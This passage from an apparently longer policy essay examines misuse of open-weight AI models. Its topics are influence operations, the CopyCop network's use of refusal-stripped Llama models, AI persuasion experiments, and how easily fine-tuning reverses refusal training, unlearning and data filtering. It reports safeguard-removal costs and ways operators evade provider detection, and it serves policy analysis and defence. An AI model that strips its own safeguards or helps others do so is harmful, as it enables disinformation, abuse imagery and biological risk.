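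Providers find these operations in several ways. Meta gave OpenAI the lead that exposed the campaign in Africa. OpenAI found the fake Burke Institute by investigating AI-written posts. Anthropic uses classifiers that check prompts and outputs, along with tools that look for patterns across many conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The American radio station WDBO reports that nine of them were influence operations. A social media company usually has to wait until an operation starts posting, but WDBO quotes Anthropic as saying that "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built."

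These reports miss models that propagandists run on their own servers, and such use is discovered mainly when someone is careless. The ChatGPT user in the Takaichi case mentioned that teams in the same province had tried the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines. If that user had edited their own reports with DeepSeek instead of ChatGPT, OpenAI would not have known about the operation or the other teams' use of local models.

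Yet many operators who could avoid closed services still use them. The Chinese groups that OpenAI banned in June 2026 had capable Chinese open models available, but they disguised their location to use ChatGPT. OpenAI could not tell why. Perhaps ChatGPT did the work better, or the operators weren't much afraid of losing an account.

### CopyCop's private models

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, is the best-documented case of an influence operation running its own models. John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs it with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* reports that CopyCop's sites were publishing over 19,000 articles a month in 2024.

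*CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, concludes that the network very likely generates its articles on its own servers, which the GRU reportedly helped pay for. Dougan told French media as much, and the footage shows a script that calls a program for running models locally. Dougan had also spoken of using an "uncensored" version of Meta's open-weight Llama. Recorded Future identified two likely candidates, both small versions of Llama 3 that others had altered to remove refusals and posted for anyone to download.

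With a private model, Dougan did not have to worry about bans or refusals. He had complained that Western models were biased against Russia, and had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to retrain them on. The network set up at least 300 websites in the first nine months of 2025 and began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. It isn't clear how much of this needed open weights, since closed models can also translate and rewrite news.

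The private models also made embarrassing mistakes. One supposed exclusive about a Russian attack ended with a note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". Recorded Future suspects that removing a model's refusals makes it worse at following instructions. The models were small, and anyone setting up such a network in late 2026 could choose much better ones.

There is little sign that the extra articles brought in readers. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* found in June 2024 that almost nobody was sharing the network's new AI-generated content. Of 35 American-themed sites that Recorded Future found in April 2025, only six had carried CopyCop's own stories or received any mention on social media. The other 29 just republished rewritten news.

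Some CopyCop stories reach large audiences and regularly score 3 or 4 on the Breakout Scale. These are mostly targeted fabrications, such as forged documents and fake interviews with whistleblowers, and friendly influencers spread them. The rewritten news helps by making the sites look like real outlets. Some of the interviews are deepfakes, so image, video and voice models may matter more to CopyCop's reach than language models do. Recorded Future does not identify the software behind the deepfakes.

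The argument about reach applies only to human audiences. Dougan has said openly that he also aims to influence AI models, which may learn from the articles in training or find them in a web search. Publishing many articles could therefore be useful even if nobody visits the sites, because a chatbot might treat the same story on several of them as independent confirmation. Open models make the articles cheap to produce, and no provider can interrupt their production. This doesn't show how often chatbots repeat CopyCop's claims, and search engines and AI companies can reduce the effect by excluding its sites.

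### Persuasion in conversation

Most of these operations publish posts or articles, but a model can also argue with each person individually. People seem to be a much poorer substitute for AI in these individual arguments than in writing posts or articles.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people try to change participants' minds about British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat, and a comparison group chatted about something non-political. Ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters who had trained against the AI by 9.7. The AI models shifted them by about 14.

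The AI's lead over these debaters disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. It seems to have won by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation without those limits and 12 with them. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

This weakens the claim that people can easily replace the model, but it doesn't show that open weights add much. All six AI models in the study were closed, and they argued for the positions the researchers gave them. If closed services allow this kind of persuasion, q is close to zero and the uplift hardly affects the gap.

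Open weights would matter more if fine-tuning could make a model unusually persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this as part of a study with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. They tried two methods on a small and a large version of Llama 3.1:

- They trained the models further on about 9,000 persuasive conversations. This changed the weights but added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.
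- They had the models write at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it expected to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points on average. The small model rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger closed model.

Little of the second result depended on having Llama's weights, although it looks like a sizeable fine-tuning gain for a model that can run on a laptop. Picking the best of 12 replies doesn't change the weights, and it also works with closed models, where it added about 0.6 points. A version of GPT-4o picked the replies. The researchers had fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations, and few propagandists have that kind of data. Someone with open weights could build a similar system without any provider noticing, so f is probably above zero, but it seems small on this evidence.

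The participants in both studies had also signed up for paid surveys. In the 2025 study, they could stop after two exchanges without losing their pay, but they stayed for an average of seven, or about nine minutes. This suggests people may be more willing to discuss politics with a machine than expected. But someone scrolling through social media hasn't agreed to a discussion, and an influence operation would have to start one without revealing itself. Victims of romance scams do talk to strangers for weeks, but probably not about politics.

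The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. If the small Llama model's three-point effect faded at the same rate, less than half a point would remain. An operation could repeat the conversations, but it would have to hold people's attention for months.

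Even so, a small lasting shift could decide a close election if an operation reached enough voters. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI for two-way text conversations. If many people were willing to have these conversations, cheap open models could add more to the risk than they seem to now.

### Watermarks and account behaviour

A closed provider can add a watermark (a hidden pattern in the text, image or sound) or a provenance mark (information attached to the file about its origin). Users of an open-weight model can avoid both, though they may have to fine-tune the model to remove a watermark built into its weights. Tse and colleagues argue that this makes AI-made disinformation much harder for platforms and fact-checkers to recognise.

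Losing the marks that identify AI output probably matters little for text. Even a perfect AI detector would miss much propaganda, because people write it too, and would flag many harmless posts written with AI. Telling readers that a message came from AI has not made it less persuasive in experiments, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. Marks could be more useful on a fake video of a politician, where it matters a great deal whether the scene happened. But a missing mark proves nothing as long as most genuine videos also lack one.

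The loss of logs may matter more. OpenAI linked seemingly unrelated accounts by matching their posts to text in ChatGPT's records. If an operation ran its model privately, nobody outside it could do this.

Platforms can still look at how accounts behave, whichever model wrote the posts. In the cases above, investigators noticed these signs:

- Five accounts impersonating the same Chinese dissident joined Bluesky on the same day.
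- Facebook pages posing as Argentine news outlets had managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan.
- A page called Kenya Watchtower had previously been called Farmtown5.
- New X accounts with few or no followers quoted the same post within hours of one another.
- Two influencers shared CopyCop-linked stories with identical wording within 20 minutes.

Platforms do act on such evidence. Without help from OpenAI, X appears to have suspended the accounts that quoted the same post. The user behind the Takaichi campaign reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

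AI can make some of these signs less obvious, for example by wording each post differently. One of the Chinese groups that OpenAI banned in June had studied how Facebook detects coordination, and planned to use backup accounts and believable everyday personas. The operations that reached real news outlets are even harder for platforms to stop, because a newspaper's account shares the story and its readers pass it on.

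## Which harms can be trained out of an open model

A developer can change a model's abilities before publishing its weights. If the model never learned to draw naked bodies, someone who downloads it gains little from running it without a filter, at least until they train it to draw them.

The invented figures for sexual imagery show how much depends on that last step. Each attempt had a 0.95 chance of success with the open model and 0.20 with the best substitute. Suppose the developer leaves sexual images out of the training data, so that the released model is no better than the substitute, and one user in five retrains it or finds a version someone else has retrained. The average chance of success is then 0.35. If everyone can find a retrained version, the chance returns to 0.95 and leaving the images out has made no difference.

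### Separability

A harm is separable if a developer can keep the knowledge it requires out of training without making the model worse at ordinary tasks. Sexual imagery is fairly separable, since an image model can learn to draw landscapes, products and clothed people without training on pornography. Some specialist biology is also separable, because few users need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses and only a small share of documents contain it.

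Developers may be able to separate even closely related subjects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes an attempt to remove medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from language models while keeping biology. The researchers filtered individual words and phrases out of the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, handled medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It did little better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are far larger.

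Coding is much harder to separate from hacking. Bengio and colleagues use this problem as their example of a trade-off between safety and usefulness, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering could limit offensive hacking without harming defensive work. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss suggest a further difficulty, because general weaknesses limited the model's hacking, and programmers want developers to fix those same weaknesses.

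Persuasion and fluent writing are probably the hardest to separate from useful abilities. Writing a phishing email takes the same skills as writing any other polite email. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI seemed to out-argue people by making more factual claims, so a developer who wanted a less persuasive model might have to give it fewer facts. The filtering experiments described here did not test hacking or persuasion, so these judgements are inferences.

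*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) discusses models whose developers had filtered toxic writing out of the training data. Some of these models were easier to manipulate into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found only in certain documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which need no special knowledge.

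### Three kinds of safeguard

Unlike the removable filter that came with Stable Diffusion, some safeguards are part of the weights themselves. They are of three main kinds.

The most common method is refusal training, which rewards a model for declining harmful requests. It works reasonably well when people use the model as released. But it changes the model's responses without removing the underlying knowledge, so a little further training can bring the harmful answers back.

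Developers can also try to make a finished model resist tampering. One method, unlearning, trains the model to lose particular knowledge. Another, circuit breaking, scrambles its internal processing when a forbidden topic comes up. These methods have mostly proved fragile, and Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. Some newer methods do better. Kamachee and colleagues cite one that let image models withstand up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content, where each step is one small adjustment to the weights. But Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make tampering more difficult.

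The third safeguard is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the material, which leaves nothing in the weights for a user to recover. However, a developer may discover a mistake in the filter only after a long and expensive training run.

### Filtering biology out of a language model

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained some of them on filtered data. The filter first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strict version removed all of them, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a second program in the last phase of training to keep flagged documents that seemed harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

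The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their scores on other subjects did not fall.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the biology they had missed. The models showed substantial resistance to up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as models with only the older safeguards could withstand. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own business can accidentally undo circuit breaking, but harmless training of this kind did not restore the biology knowledge that filtering had kept out.

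When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could find and use the answer about as well as the unfiltered ones. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and information supplied in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can look up the passage could also read it without a model. That is a fair point about simple facts, but it is less reassuring for troubleshooting, where a person may have the right paper and still not understand why an experiment failed. A filtered model that can search the web might recover much of what its developer left out, and OpenAI found that browsing accounted for a good part of gpt-oss's improvement in biology.

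Resistance to 10,000 steps can also be cheap to overcome. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing time to reverse this filter would cost less than $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues think the data could be the main obstacle. The dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise. But if the first person to retrain the model shared it, others would not have to pay for the data again.

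These results came from small models answering test questions, and may not hold for commercial models. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI tried one form of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Developers rarely disclose how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell whether a failure is due to the method or to how they applied it.

### Restoring viruses to biological design models

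Filtering should be easier for models of DNA and proteins, because scientific databases already label sequences by the organism they come from. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi out of its training data. The openly released version of the protein model ESM3 was trained on data without many viral proteins.

Maiwald and colleagues tested such filtering by training protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral data. In one test, the models predicted how a change to a protein would affect it. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins (the true figure could be anywhere from 13% to 60%), but 99% as much on other proteins. This is strong evidence that a model's ability with viral proteins is separable from its ability with other proteins.

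But fine-tuning on the missing data easily reversed the filter, restoring nearly all the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, this cost $47 to $79 in computing time. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models. Most of the relevant data is public, so collecting it is also less of a barrier than it would be for a language model.

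Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, got a similar result with Evo 2 itself. Fine-tuning raised the correlation between its predictions about changes to human viruses and laboratory measurements from almost nothing (0.034) to a weak level (0.164), close to that of a model trained on unfiltered data. Some of this ability was already in the original weights, even though the training data contained no such viruses. Wei and colleagues stress that the ability remained modest and would be hard to exploit. The tests measure how well a model understands viral sequences, and nobody yet knows how to translate such scores into a risk of harm.

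Both studies give some support to controlling data as well as models. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on one group of viruses helped with their close relatives but much less with more distant ones. The protein models also depended on data from each virus family. Restricting access to new data on the most dangerous viruses could therefore keep a filter effective for longer, though it is too late to restrict sequences that are already public.

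### Image and video models

A developer cannot stop an image model from producing child sexual abuse material just by removing that material from the training data, because image models combine concepts they learned separately. A model trained on images of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce abuse images even if its training data contained none. The developer also has to leave out either images of children or sexual content.

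In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested the first option. For legal and ethical reasons, they used pictures of children wearing glasses as a stand-in for abuse images. They compared more than 20 automatic methods for detecting children in a dataset. The best method found 94% of the pictures of children, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the test pictures without children. Even at that detection rate, millions of pictures of children would remain in the largest datasets.

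The researchers then trained image models on filtered and unfiltered data. Filtering made it harder to generate a child with glasses, but 12 prompts were enough for a 95% chance of getting a picture that viewers judged to show one. The children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining protection, and filtering made no significant difference when the researchers taught a model to depict a particular child. The filtered models were also worse at drawing playgrounds and young women. Children are therefore much harder to separate from other subjects than the phrase "remove them from the data" suggests, and Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering methods do not protect open models at all.

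Leaving sexual content out of the training data seems to have fewer drawbacks and also addresses sexual images of adults. Stability AI tried this with Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, but seems to have abandoned it with SDXL the following July. Kamachee and colleagues compared three generations of Stable Diffusion on the model-sharing site Civitai.

| Model | Sexual content in training data | Results of searches for sexual images | Altered versions tagged as sexual | Sexual versions per 100 others |
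|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Yes | More than 179,000 | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered | 128 | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | Apparently yes | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | 69 |

The fall from 37,075 sexual versions to 186 overstates the filter's direct effect, because people made far fewer versions of Stable Diffusion 2 for any purpose. The ratios in the last column imply about 76,000 non-sexual versions of the first generation and about 930 of the second, so sexual versions fell about 200-fold while others fell about 80-fold. The filter may have caused some of the general decline, since one Reddit user said people had abandoned the model because it could not make sexual content. But other users also disliked how it handled celebrities and artists' styles.

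A developer's statement that it filtered its data is weak evidence that it did so well. Alibaba's report on its video model Wan 2.1 has one sentence about removing inappropriate content, yet Wan became a leading tool for making sexual videos. Kamachee and colleagues looked for information about safeguards from the developers of ten popular video models. None of the developers mentioned testing whether their models could be fine-tuned to produce sexual content.

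Filtering sexual images out of training data could become more useful, even though users can reverse it. It added only a little work for offenders who already had to fine-tune a model to reproduce a person's likeness. Newer models can do that from a single picture, so the lack of sexual training data may be the main obstacle for an unskilled user.

### Other developers and the argument from friction

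Filtering one model doesn't stop people from using another developer's unfiltered model. When Stable Diffusion 2 was filtered, users who wanted sexual images stayed with the first generation. Few people retrained the filtered model for sexual content, but perhaps only because they already had a better one, which makes the comparison on Civitai hard to interpret.

Released models and datasets also stay in use for years. In December 2023, researchers found abuse images in LAION-5B, the dataset used to train the first Stable Diffusion models. Its creators published a cleaned version the following August, but this did not change the models already trained on the original.

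Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reply that safeguards can reduce harm without preventing it. Their comparison with online piracy concerned how easily people can find something, but filtering can also reduce harm in other ways. A filtered model is less likely to produce explicit images that nobody asked for. People who want to abuse it have to take an extra step, and the law can more easily target someone who has deliberately removed a safeguard. Early choices by large developers may also shape what users and competitors expect.

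The reply is most convincing for harms committed by many casual users, such as making fake nudes of classmates. But nudify apps weaken it even there, because an app's operator has to find or retrain a suitable model only once, and the customers never have to do it themselves.

Friction is a weaker defence against a biological attack, where one determined person could do enormous harm. It may still stop someone who knows some biology but not how to fine-tune a model, unless someone else publishes a retrained version. A developer also has more reason to filter if its model is more capable than existing open ones.

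Filtering also hinders legitimate users. A scientist developing vaccines may need the viral data that a cautious developer leaves out. Because these filters are weak, though, a research group can restore the missing ability as easily as an attacker can, which makes this objection less serious. Maiwald and colleagues also describe a training technique that stores sensitive knowledge in a small part of a model. The developer can remove that part before publishing the weights and keep a complete version for trusted users.

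Filtering out sexual content also restricts consenting adults, and this is harder to avoid. Some want to make sexual images of themselves or of invented people, and Kamachee and colleagues note that this takes nearly the same abilities as making abusive images. Some countries may also protect these uses as free expression. A developer who filters out sexual content decides that reducing abuse matters more than these uses. That may well be right for a general-purpose image model, but it deprives people of something lawful.

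### What model-sharing sites can do

Sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face can refuse to host altered models made for abuse. This works best when users depend on altered models and the purpose of each is easy to recognise. Add-ons that reproduce a real person's likeness often meet both conditions, since the person's name or picture helps others find the add-on.

Hosts sometimes act only under pressure. Civitai banned such models only after new regulations and demands from payment companies. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms often associated with abusive imagery and found more than 29,000 models. Many of these may be lawful, since a suggestive name doesn't prove that a model is for abuse, but the number gives an idea of how much the sites would have to check. Removing the abusive ones would mostly affect casual users and the people who build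 apps for them, since committed offenders have their own forums.

Moderation could also support the filtering of biological data. If someone published a language model retrained to restore dangerous knowledge, a host could remove it or limit it to verified researchers. This would keep one person's retrained model from becoming available to everyone, though an attacker could still do the retraining themselves.

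Hosts can do less about fraud and influence operations. They could remove the thousands of text models that users have altered to stop refusing requests, which might have inconvenienced the Russian network CopyCop. But people also use these models for research and fiction, and most scammers and propagandists can manage with an ordinary model. The hackers of autumn 2026 also seem to have used standard releases, so a ban on altered versions would not have affected them.
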